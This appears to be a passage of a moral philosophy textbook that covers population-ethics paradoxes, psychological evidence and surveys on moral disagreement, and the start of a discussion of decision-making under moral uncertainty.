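Average utilitarians reject step 1 of the mere addition paradox, because adding people at 40 lowers the average from 100 to 70. But if a hundred people live at 100, adding another hundred at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one person at −10 lowers it only to about 98.9. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer adding the person whose life is worse than nothing. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. An average utilitarian would also want to create more people at −90 if almost everyone lived at −100, since they would raise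 the average, an implication Parfit thought absurd.

Ng proposed a compromise that resembles adding up welfare in small populations and averaging it in large ones. It multiplies average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, with one term for each person and *k* between 0 and 1. Arrhenius shows that this also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose *k* is 0.9 and the population starts as one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives an average of 34 and a value of 34 × 2.71, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives a higher value, 49.5 × 1.9, or about 94.

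Choosing *k* close to 1 makes such results rarer, but it also brings the compromise closer to simply adding up welfare. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, examined two leading compromises of this type under plausible assumptions about how many people live across all of history and how well off they are. They found that if the two views satisfied even a very weak form of Mere Addition, they would be so close to adding up welfare that they would have repugnant results too.

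Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. If the critical level is 10, a life at 5 is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse. Adding thirty people at 5 then has a value of −150, and adding one person at −90 has a value of −100, so the view implies that it is better to add the person in agony. A defender could correctly reply that this follows if adding people at 5 really is bad, but the implication makes it harder to believe that adding them is bad.

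A critical level also allows a milder form of the repugnant conclusion, since ten trillion people at 10.2 would be better than ten billion at 100. With a higher critical level, those ten trillion lives would have to be better, but adding a wider range of good lives would then count as making the world worse.

In a paper in *Economics Letters*, Spears and Franz identify a constraint on other formulas that might avoid both conclusions. They show that, under weak conditions, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is equivalent to accepting Mere Addition. Anyone who accepts those conditions but rejects Mere Addition must therefore accept that adding miserable people is sometimes better than adding happy ones.

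### Counting only effects on particular people

Perhaps the mistake is to think that creating a happy person makes things better at all. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, quotes Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people." Broome thinks most non-philosophers share this attitude. For example, when economists calculate the benefits of a safer road, they count the lives it will save but not the children the survivors will later have.

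One defence of the slogan is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. This person-affecting view conflicts with some firm judgements. Suppose a couple can have a child with a welfare level of 40 this year, or wait and have a different child with a level of 80. If they don't wait, their child has no complaint, because that child would never have existed if they had waited. Yet it seems better to wait. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also affects public policy, because major changes in how people live change who meets whom, and so which children they have.

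The person-affecting view doesn't even give us a reason to prefer the ten billion excellent lives. If the two populations have no members in common, nobody would be better off in one than in the other.

Most people who are neutral about creating happy people also think it is wrong to create a child who will live in agony. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry. It is hard to see why a child's misery should be a reason against creating that child if another child's happiness is no reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, note that the asymmetry is popular among philosophers who aren't utilitarians but has been surprisingly difficult to defend. They find Johann Frick's recent defence more plausible than earlier ones but still see problems with it.

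### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and others suggest that "better than" may not be transitive. We could then keep all three judgements, that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B.

Denying transitivity causes trouble when someone has to choose. Suppose the original people would be at 101 in A+, so that A+ seems clearly better than A. A planner who has settled on A should be willing to pay a small fee to switch to A+, another to switch to B, and a third to switch back to A, ending up with the original plan and less money. To avoid this, we could let the ranking of two plans depend on what other plans are available. *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations* (Cato, 2025) gives a rule for choosing that avoids the mere addition paradox, but also shows that the paradox returns under fairly weak requirements of consistency between choices.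 *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove the impossibility theorems without assuming transitivity, so denying it doesn't remove the conflict between the other conditions.

### Is there a level below which numbers can't help?

Parfit later gave another argument for the repugnant conclusion, though he hoped to resist that conclusion. The argument starts with a large population whose lives are all excellent. It seems that adding enough people could make up for a slight loss in each person's welfare. After enough of these losses, each more than made up for by extra people, everyone's life would be barely worth living.

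Broome objects that welfare could keep falling without ever getting as low as 0.2. It might go from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving its distance from 50 each time but never reaching it. So we can accept that, at every level, adding enough people can outweigh some slight loss of welfare, and still deny that any number of people at 0.2 would be better than ten billion at 100.

This is a good reply to Parfit's later argument, but it doesn't answer the mere addition paradox, where welfare falls by a quarter in each round, or the theorem above, which needs only three steps. Anyone who thinks that a larger population can't make up for welfare below 50 must still reject a premise of each.

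Another problem is that if we go from a welfare level of 100 to 0.2 in a finite number of tiny steps, one of these steps must be a loss that no number of extra people could make up for. Thomas suggests thinking of such a step as the welfare someone gets from one gram of chocolate. It is strange that so small a difference could matter that much. Broome answers that we can't trust intuition to distinguish "for every population, there is some loss small enough to make up for" from "there is some small loss that we can make up for in every population", and that only the second claim causes trouble.

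### Accepting the conclusion

The remaining option is to accept that the ten trillion lives are better. Philosophers who do so usually try to explain why this seems so wrong. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) collects several explanations. Nobody can really imagine ten trillion people. When we compare the populations, we may picture ourselves as members and choose the one we would rather live in. We may also picture a life barely worth living as a bad life, though by definition it is slightly good.

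These explanations weaken the case against the repugnant conclusion, but they may weaken the case for it too. Someone who distrusts judgements about enormous numbers has less reason to accept Inequality Aversion, which also depends on such a judgement.

Zuber and colleagues also argue that some rival views have similar results. Suppose a trillion people have already lived at a welfare level of −100. Adding ten billion people at 100 would raise the average to about −98, while adding ten trillion at 0.2 would raise it to about −9. In this case, an average utilitarian must prefer to add the ten trillion, even though the ten billion would have far better lives.

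The paper is an unusual joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, published in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed on three points:

1. A theory isn't necessarily inadequate because it implies the repugnant conclusion.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other features of theories of population ethics matter too, and may turn out to be decisive.

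The signatories took no position on whether the repugnant conclusion is true, and they disagreed about the reasons for their three points. One of them, Torbjörn Tännsjö, has argued that we should accept the conclusion, while another, Broome, doesn't think Parfit's later argument gives us any reason to accept it. The signatories note that Parfit, late in life, called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, because a strong argument can be right even if its conclusion is implausible. They admit that he might never have agreed with their three points.

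The statement hasn't ended the search for a way to avoid the conclusion. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), neither of whom signed the statement, still describe the conclusion as apparently unacceptable in *The Repugnant Conclusion*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the forthcoming *Repugnance without Mere Addition* proves that a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion is difficult to avoid even for people who reject both Mere Addition and Dominance Addition. That version concerns which group of people it would be better to add to an existing population.

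### Disagreement within a family

Most disputes in the earlier cases were between families of theories, such as when a utilitarian and a Kantian disagreed about the transplant surgeon. Here utilitarians disagree with one another. The table gives their rankings of A, A+ and B:

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | B | A+ | A |
| Average utilitarianism | A | B | A+ |
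| Critical level of 10 | B | A+ | A |
| Critical level of 60 | A | B | A+ |

All four put B above A+ because they accept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, but they disagree about whether adding people at 40 makes things better. Even the two that rank B first disagree when the argument is repeated. A utilitarian with a critical level of 10 will approve of the added people for five rounds, but in the sixth they are at about 9.5, so by this view adding them makes the world worse.

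These utilitarians may agree on all the facts, on what makes a life go well and on counting everyone equally. They can still disagree without bias or faulty logic, because each has to give up an attractive principle and they differ over which is easiest to give up. More careful reasoning can show that they have to choose, as Arrhenius's proofs do, but it can't produce a ranking that satisfies all the principles.

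Arrhenius and Andersson point out that non-utilitarians face the same choice if they think welfare matters at all. Ross, for example, included beneficence among his prima facie duties. If two policies are consistent with the same promises and violate nobody's rights, but lead to populations of different sizes, a follower of Ross who wants to do the most good still needs to know which population is better.

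The choice may matter less in practice than in the theorems, because no government can create ten trillion people. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that, given the facts about climate change, every theory of population ethics might recommend the same policy. If so, governments could set climate policy without first deciding whether B is better than A.

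## Honour in the American South, polls of ethicists and why moral disagreement lasts

Some moral disagreements would end if everyone had the same information, reasoned well and had nothing to gain from the answer. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would continue even then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), moral realists and their opponents tend to agree that radical disagreements are the most troublesome for realism, because realists can attribute the others to familiar kinds of mistakes. How many disagreements are radical is largely a factual question, so some philosophers have turned to psychology for an answer.

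### An insult in the corridor

In the 1990s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen tried to explain why white men in the American South commit more homicides than white men in the North. The difference appears in killings that start with an argument, but not in killings during a burglary or robbery. In surveys, white southern men were no more likely than northerners to agree that "Many people only learn through violence", but more likely to approve of a man who punched a drunk for bumping into him and his wife. Nisbett and Cohen concluded that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man loses standing if he does not respond to an insult.

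Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), tested this idea on white male students at the University of Michigan, some of whom had grown up in the South. Each student had to carry a form down a narrow corridor, past an actor pretending to work at a filing cabinet. As some of the students came back, the actor slammed the drawer, bumped into them and called them an "asshole". The others made the same walk without the insult.

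After the walk, 83 students wrote an ending to a story in which a man tries to kiss someone else's fiancée. The table gives the share who ended it with an injury or a threat. In another experiment, the researchers measured cortisol and testosterone in the saliva of 173 students before and after the walk. Cortisol rises with stress, and testosterone is associated with aggression and dominance.

| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
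|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ending to the story | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In a final experiment with 148 students, a man 6 feet 3 inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked straight at each student in a corridor too narrow for two. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was 108 inches away, while insulted southerners kept going until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to the northerners. Southerners insulted in front of a witness also expected the witness to think them less manly.

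The researchers mostly compared the insulted southerners with the average of the other three groups, which for cortisol meant comparing 79 per cent with 38 per cent. If the insult had no special effect on southerners, a difference that large would still turn up by chance about 3 times in 100, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) found a statistically clear result only for the corridor game, and reported no known attempt to repeat the experiments. Several other measures showed no effect of the insult, including how students completed ambiguous words and how large an electric shock they volunteered to take. Researchers elsewhere have since found that insulted people who care a lot about honour get angrier than insulted people who don't. That supports the link between honour and anger at insults but doesn't compare the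 two regions.

The students may also have been unusual, since they came from well-off families and the southerners had chosen to study in the North. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a more typical sample would have shown a larger difference.

For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to companies across the United States in the name of a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over honour. Southern and western companies sent more understanding and cooperative replies than northern ones. The regions responded much alike to a comparison letter from an applicant who had stolen a car. The researchers also sent newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed an insult to someone's family, and southern papers wrote about the attacker more sympathetically. Replication Index points out that some of the regional differences in the letter study were not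 statistically significant.

Nisbett and Cohen trace the South's honour culture to herding. Thieves can drive off a herd overnight, so where the law is weak, a herdsman is safer if everyone knows he will fight over small things. Many early white settlers in the South came from herding areas on the fringes of Britain, including parts of Scotland, and on the southern frontier the law was often corrupt or too far away to help. In their account, the habit continued after herding declined. Cohen and colleagues accept that some evidence supports explanations based on the South's heat, poverty and history of slavery, but think honour is the best single explanation. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) describes the idea that honour norms exist to deter attackers as speculation, and it is harder to test than the students' reactions.

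### Would the disagreement survive reflection?

Doris and Stich think nobody can get far in ethics "without stubbing one's toe on empirical claims". With Alexandra Plakias, they used the honour studies to argue that some moral disagreement is probably radical. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, people who know the facts, are unbiased and reason well should mostly agree about moral questions.
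2. White northerners and white southerners disagree about whether a man may answer an insult with violence.
3. Neither ignorance of the facts nor any other obvious distortion explains this disagreement.
4. So it would probably continue under ideal conditions, which counts against moral realism.

The letter study gives some support to the third premise. Employers in both regions read the same account of the killing, and none had anything to gain by sympathising with a stranger. But Doris and his co-authors present their conclusion as tentative.

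Most of the laboratory results, however, don't measure moral judgement. A student whose cortisol rises, or who refuses to step aside, hasn't claimed that violence is right, and may later think he behaved badly. The surveys and letters are better evidence of moral opinions, and the people who answered them had not just been insulted.

A realist can also look for a hidden disagreement about facts. If a man who ignores an insult in some places is likely to suffer a worse attack later, hitting back might be self-defence, and a northerner could approve of it there without giving up any principle. C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that people on the two sides of such disputes share the same moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, replies that this argument fails. It does seem a poor fit for rich students in Michigan, who had no cattle to protect. But if southerners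 still believe, wrongly, that hitting back keeps them safe, correcting that factual mistake might end the disagreement.

David Brink suggests that people go wrong in ethics by not thinking systematically enough. Nobody asked the employers to compare their sympathy for the applicant with their other beliefs about killing. An employer who did so might decide that no insult justifies killing, or that northerners care too little about dignity. The studies don't show which conclusion employers would reach, so we can't tell from them whether the disagreement would survive reflective equilibrium.

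Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people, addressed the question more directly. Brandt found that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans. He looked for differences in factual belief that might explain this, but thought there were none. Michele Moody-Adams has criticised his conclusions, and it is hard to see how any researcher could rule out every relevant difference in belief. The honour studies and Brandt's work make radical disagreement plausible but don't establish it.

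### What each explanation predicts

Philosophers have proposed several causes of moral disagreement, and each predicts something different about when people will come to agree.

| Proposed cause | What we should expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different factual beliefs | People move closer together once they agree about the facts |
| Self-interest | Opinions follow what people stand to lose, and those with nothing at stake mostly agree |
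| Bias or too little reflection | Careful, well-trained people disagree less than others |
| Ways of life | Opinions follow local practice and change when it changes |
| Burdens of judgement | Fair and informed people still disagree, mostly where several values conflict |

Different factual beliefs explain some moral disputes. Two people who argue about the death penalty may disagree only about whether it deters murder. One test is to ask each of them what they would think if they were wrong about deterrence. Someone who supports executions only as a deterrent should change sides, while someone who thinks murderers deserve to die will not.

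Self-interest is a good explanation of why people with money resist Singer's conclusion about Dana's salary. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has suggested that it also helps explain why people disagree more in ethics than in other fields. But it can't explain disagreement about the man on the footbridge, since hardly anyone who considers the case expects to be in that situation.

The idea that opinions follow ways of life comes from the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote that "people approve of monogamy because they participate in a monogamous life". He thought the causation usually runs this way, rather than people adopting monogamy because they first see that it is right. This fits the herding explanation well, but it doesn't explain reformers as easily. Some people who grew up in slave-owning societies, and profited from slavery, came to condemn it. A defender of Mackie's view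 can reply that reformers extend principles their society already accepts, but that would mean argument also helps to change moral opinions.

John Rawls introduced the term "burdens of judgement" in *Political Liberalism* (1993) for the reasons people disagree even when nobody is selfish or stupid. The evidence is often complicated, and people can agree about which considerations matter but still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are also vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they apply them. For example, two doctors may agree that the number of lives saved and the years of life saved both matter. If one has spent a career treating children and the other has worked with the elderly, they may never agree about who should get the last ventilator.

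These causes can operate together, so realists don't need to choose one. Derek Parfit, who hoped the main theories would converge, argued that it was too early to give up, because religion had constrained moral inquiry for most of history and people had been doing secular ethics for only a short time. That is a reasonable reason for patience, but it would be more convincing with some sign that the people who have reflected most are moving closer to agreement.

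### What philosophers believe

If too little reflection causes most moral disagreement, moral philosophers should disagree much less than other people, because they have had years to study one another's arguments. Rawls's explanation implies that the difference may not be so large.

In 2020 the database PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

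| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which normative theory? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Turn the trolley to save five? | Switch 63%, don't switch 13% |
| Push the man off the footbridge? | Push 22%, don't push 56% |

Philosophers could choose more than one theory. Some 25 per cent chose only virtue ethics, 21 per cent only consequentialism and 20 per cent only deontology. The rest gave a mixed or different answer.

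The philosophers agreed more about the trolley cases. A philosopher can think that pushing the man is wrong without settling on a theory. While 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, only 22 per cent would push, so some who lean towards consequentialism evidently wouldn't push or aren't sure. Visitors to the Moral Machine were more willing to sacrifice the man, at 51 per cent, though they answered a differently worded question.

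PhilPapers had run an earlier survey in 2009, so the organisers could check whether people who answered both times had changed their minds. Among these people, most views gained or lost less than 2 percentage points on the organisers' measure, but virtue ethics gained 4.4, consequentialism lost 4.0 and refusing to turn the trolley gained 5.9. After eleven years, the respondents were not noticeably closer to agreeing on a theory.

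The survey has limits. More than three-quarters of those invited didn't finish it. It covered philosophers who publish in English, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. About 80 per cent placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking countries. A survey of Confucian scholars in China might have given quite different results.

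### Agreement on practical questions

Philosophers who can't agree on a theory may still agree about what to do. Boespflug (2025), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveyed philosophers on roughly a hundred issues. For his first study, he advertised on two popular philosophy websites and analysed answers from 364 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom worked in ethics. Because these volunteers might be unusual, he then invited 136 ethicists from a random selection of American universities and colleges, and 48 replied.

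Both groups split fairly evenly over normative theory, though about 43 per cent of the second favoured virtue ethics. But on most practical questions, one side had a clear majority. Leaving out those with no opinion, 91 per cent in the first study thought abortion should generally be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. The figure fell to about 82 per cent for the next three months and 51 per cent for the last three. Of those who worked on punishment, 85 per cent thought capital punishment should be illegal. In the second study, 98 per cent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone condemned slavery.

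The ethicists did disagree about some practical questions, including zoos, reviving extinct species, whether employers may prefer candidates because of their race or gender, and why the state may punish people. This pattern fits Rawls's account quite well. Ethicists agree about slavery, which nearly every consideration counts against, but disagree about late abortion, where serious considerations conflict.

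*Bioethicists Today* (2024), by Pierson and colleagues, reports a survey of 824 American bioethicists. The bioethicists' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, so theory seems to make a difference in practice. They were more likely than the American public to think abortion permissible, but less likely to think it permissible to compensate organ donors. Schonfeld (2024), in *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey*, writing as president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, found the results largely unsurprising.

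### Whether a majority is likely to be right

If 85 per cent of specialists reject capital punishment, that might be good evidence that it is wrong. The usual mathematical argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. Suppose each of three judges has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they decide independently. The chance that at least two are right is

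(0.6)³ + 3 × (0.6)² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65 per cent. With 101 such judges, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. But if each judge has only a 40 per cent chance, the same arithmetic gives the majority of 101 a 2 per cent chance. And if a hundred of the judges merely copy the first, having 101 judges is no better than having one.

Before we can rely on a majority of ethicists, we have to know whether they judge independently and whether they tend to be right, and both are hard to establish. In Boespflug's surveys, liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. If most ethicists got their opinions from people with similar politics, their majorities would be much weaker evidence than their size suggests. The philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a group of advisers who always agree with one another, so once you know what one of them thinks, hearing from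 the others tells you nothing new.

Boespflug replies that political views don't neatly predict ethicists' answers, which is true of some questions. In his first study, 47 per cent of conservatives thought capital punishment should be illegal, and 80 per cent wanted background checks for all gun sales. But only 11 per cent of conservatives thought abortion should generally be legal in the first three months, compared with 91 per cent of all those who took a side. Politics clearly matters a great deal on abortion, and the 91 per cent majority partly reflects who becomes a philosopher. *Bioethicists Today* raises a similar worry, since it found bioethics less diverse than other academic fields.

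The majority may still be right. Studying moral philosophy might make people more liberal, in which case their agreement would result from reflection rather than selection. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the same students' opinions before and after their training.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested the reliability of philosophers' judgements more directly in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge tends to judge turning a trolley more harshly than someone who sees the trolley case first. The order can't affect whether either act is right, yet it influenced philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double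 effect.

In a second paper, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers were answering too quickly by making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other versions of each case. The effect of order was no smaller for these participants. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. This is worrying for anyone who tests theories against verdicts on cases. The result resembles Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulation, in which reasoners' views diverged when they met the same cases in different orders.

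The experiments involved difficult cases, though. No order of examples is likely to persuade many philosophers to approve of slavery. The experiments give us more reason to distrust fine distinctions between unfamiliar cases than to distrust moral judgement in general.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie used moral disagreement to support the conclusion that there are no moral facts. His argument from relativity, in *Ethics* (1977), starts from the variety of moral codes in different societies, periods and social classes. He knew that disagreement alone doesn't prove this conclusion, because scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they speculate from too little evidence, while moral codes differ because people live differently. This seemed to him more plausible than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them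 badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation implies only that we don't need moral facts to explain why opinions vary, not that there are no moral facts. Even if people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, monogamy might still be right, or wrong, or neither. Gilbert Harman claimed more broadly that we don't need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If he was right, we have less reason to believe in them. But a realist might believe in them for another reason, such as that we can't decide what to do without assuming that some answers are better than others.

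A more direct argument needs a premise like Michael Smith's, which ties realism to agreement among rational inquirers, or David Wiggins's, that if something is true, people in favourable circumstances will come to agree on it. A realist could reject both premises and hold that some moral truths are beyond our reach. Few realists want to say this of all moral truths, since a morality nobody could know would be of little use. More often they say that we can know some moral truths in good conditions, and that most people are not in such conditions.

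They can also point to questions on which opinion has converged, such as slavery. Philosophers' deepest disputes are about general theory. People can know that slavery is wrong without knowing whether Kant or Mill gave the right explanation, just as they knew that dropped stones fall long before Newton. Enoch also argues, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, that disagreement about right and wrong doesn't undermine moral realism.

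Another reply is that some moral questions have no correct answer. The word "bald" is vague. Some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, but there may be no fact about whether a man with a few hundred hairs is. Similarly, there may be no exact number of lives that must be at stake before a threshold deontologist should permit killing an innocent person. Some values may also be impossible to measure against each other. A realist can accept that some hard cases have no correct answer and still insist that slavery is wrong.

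However, competent people should notice when a question has no answer. Nobody argues passionately about the exact number of hairs that makes a man bald, but philosophers argue passionately about abortion and eating meat, and many are confident in their views. The realist could reply that indeterminacy is harder to recognise in ethics, where so much depends on the answer. About a quarter of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey chose neither option in the trolley case, though for various reasons. Indeterminacy probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, but it doesn't fit the disputes in which both sides are surest.

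Relativists instead conclude from the same facts that a northerner who calls a revenge attack wrong and a southerner who denies it can both be telling the truth, because "wrong" means "against the standards of my community". The two certainly seem to disagree, but on this view they don't, any more than two people on the phone who say "It's raining here" and "It isn't raining here". The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined people who apply the word "good" to quite different things but all use it to commend. He thought they would really be disagreeing, and concluded that moral statements work more like commands than descriptions.

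Hare's example is also a problem for realists. If the meaning of "good" depends on what people apply it to, his speakers mean different things by it and there is no single fact for them to disagree about. Realists therefore need a theory on which people can share a concept while making very different mistakes in applying it. Dogramaci (2021) argues that, on some of the most influential theories of what gives our thoughts their content, moral disagreement does not threaten common-sense realism.

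### McGrath and disagreement between equals

Sarah McGrath's argument, published in 2008, leaves open whether there are moral facts and asks whether we know them. Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill. You are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, but you get $43 and your friend gets $45. You shouldn't simply assume that your friend made the mistake. McGrath applies this to ethics:

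1. Your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are.
2. Many of our beliefs about contested moral questions, such as capital punishment, are like this.
3. So those beliefs aren't knowledge.

In philosophy, your peer is someone as well placed as you are to answer a question. Conciliationism is the view that you should become less confident when a peer disagrees with you. An advantage of McGrath's argument is that it does not require showing that a disagreement is radical. You and your friend may both be tired, and a careful recount might settle the matter, but neither of you knows the answer yet. The conclusion is therefore modest, since it allows that we might acquire moral knowledge later.

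The number of people on each side also matters. If nine friends get $43 and one gets $45, you can reasonably conclude that the tenth made a mistake. In Katia Vavova's example, if a hundred peers divide fifty to fifty, you should probably suspend judgement, but if seventy agree with you, you can be more confident. McGrath accepts something like this, and doesn't count a lone dissenter as a peer. Boespflug's surveys therefore weaken the second premise. If 85 per cent of the relevant experts oppose capital punishment, people who support it have more reason to doubt their view than those experts do, at least if the experts' judgements are fairly independent. The argument is much stronger against anyone who is certain that one of the three families of normative theory is correct, because experts are divided on that question.

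Critics of conciliationism recommend being steadfast. They say that if you have examined the arguments and found them good, someone else's rejection doesn't make them worse. In the restaurant this would be stubborn, because you know that your friend is as good at sums as you are. In ethics it is harder to tell who your peers are. There is no agreed set of correct answers to check people's records against, and someone who disagrees with you about abortion probably also disagrees about many of the things you would use to judge their moral sense. But if you count people as peers only when they share your moral outlook, no peer will ever challenge it.

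Two people with the same evidence may also be able to reach opposite conclusions and both be reasonable. In the PhilPapers survey, 70 per cent of philosophers who answered the question thought so, and Rawls's burdens of judgement suggest the same. If this view is right, a disagreement doesn't prove that either person has reasoned badly, though one of them may still be wrong.

A related argument treats disagreement as a sign that some moral beliefs aren't knowledge. According to some philosophers, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that you couldn't easily have reached a false belief by the same method. Suppose your opinion about the footbridge is correct, but you would have formed the opposite one if you had read the cases in another order. Then you were right by luck, and you didn't know the answer. The experiments on philosophers support this argument better than surveys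 do, because the people who saw different orders used much the same method. The argument doesn't apply to someone who would condemn slavery after any order of examples. However, it is hard to say exactly what counts as the same method, or how easily a mistake must have been possible.

### Do these arguments undermine themselves?

Philosophers also disagree about whether disagreement undermines knowledge, and many reject conciliationism after careful thought. A conciliationist who regards these critics as peers should therefore become less confident in the view, and so in McGrath's argument. Elga answers that a rule for handling disagreement has to make an exception for itself, because a rule that recommended its own rejection would be incoherent. Opponents suspect that this exception is ad hoc.

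Russ Shafer-Landau extends the problem beyond ethics. If persistent disagreement among experts shows that a subject contains no facts, then there are no facts about free will or about whether numbers exist. There would also be no fact about whether moral realism is true, so its opponents could not consistently say that it is in fact false. Someone who argued that all claims in disputed fields are false would have to accept that this claim is false too.

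Mackie can avoid this result if he was right that moral disagreement has a special cause in people's ways of life. Herding might explain why people approve of revenge, but it can hardly explain why some philosophers think that numbers exist. His argument applies only where opinions follow ways of life, so it doesn't automatically apply to his own opinion about ethics. But this reply depends on a factual claim about why people hold their moral views, and the evidence for it is uneven. Psychologists have offered a plausible explanation of this kind for attitudes to honour, but nobody has one for why ethicists divide into consequentialists and deontologists.

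The objection is less damaging to the weaker claim that we should be less certain. McGrath's principle could undermine itself and still be true, even if nobody can know that it is. Someone who is unsure whether disagreement among peers should matter still has some reason to be less confident, because it might matter. A Kantian who learns that most of the profession rejects Kantianism can still think it is the best theory, but would find it hard to justify being 99 per cent sure.

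## Eating meat while unsure whether animals count

Someone who isn't sure which moral theory is right still has to decide what to eat. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Harry, who is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish. He would enjoy the meat more, and he thinks animals probably don't matter morally. But if they do, eating the meat is a serious wrong, whereas choosing the vegetarian dish would at worst make his dinner a little less enjoyable.

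### Factual and moral uncertainty

Harry might be unsure of a fact, such as whether fish feel pain. But even if he knew everything about what fish feel, he could still be unsure whether their pain gives him a reason not to eat them. This second kind of doubt is called moral uncertainty.

The standard way to handle doubts about facts is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure John and the other will kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, although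 she knows it isn't the best drug for John. The option most likely to be best can therefore be a terrible choice, since B has a 50 per cent chance of being the best drug and A has none.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord adapt the case to moral uncertainty. Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Susan knows exactly what the drug will do, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's or not at all.

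| Susan's choice | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only Anne counts | Value if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half each | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, because another option would do a little better. But splitting it has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options. Susan would risk doing something very wrong by choosing either of those, so she seems to be in the same position as Jill.

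Catholic theologians argued about this problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church, held that people should avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive. They thought, for example, that people may do something if the principle that permits it is at least as probable as the one that forbids it. Harry must avoid the meat under the Jansenists' rule but may eat it under the Jesuits' rule. Neither rule depends on how serious the possible wrong is. Philosophers returned to the subject in the late twentieth century, often because of abortion, and many more took it up after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

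### Three rules for Harry's dinner

Suppose Harry has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that eating meat is harmless and 0.3 that it is gravely wrong. The table gives each option's choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for it according to a particular view. These reasons can include Harry's own enjoyment.

| | Eating is harmless (0.7) | Eating is gravely wrong (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
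|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the meat | 5 | −100 | −26.5 |
| Eat the vegetarian dish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices, including these:

- **My Favourite Theory:** follow the theory in which you have most credence.
- **My Favourite Option:** choose the option most likely to be right, taking every theory you find at all credible into account.
- **Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC):** multiply each theory's value for an option by your credence in the theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

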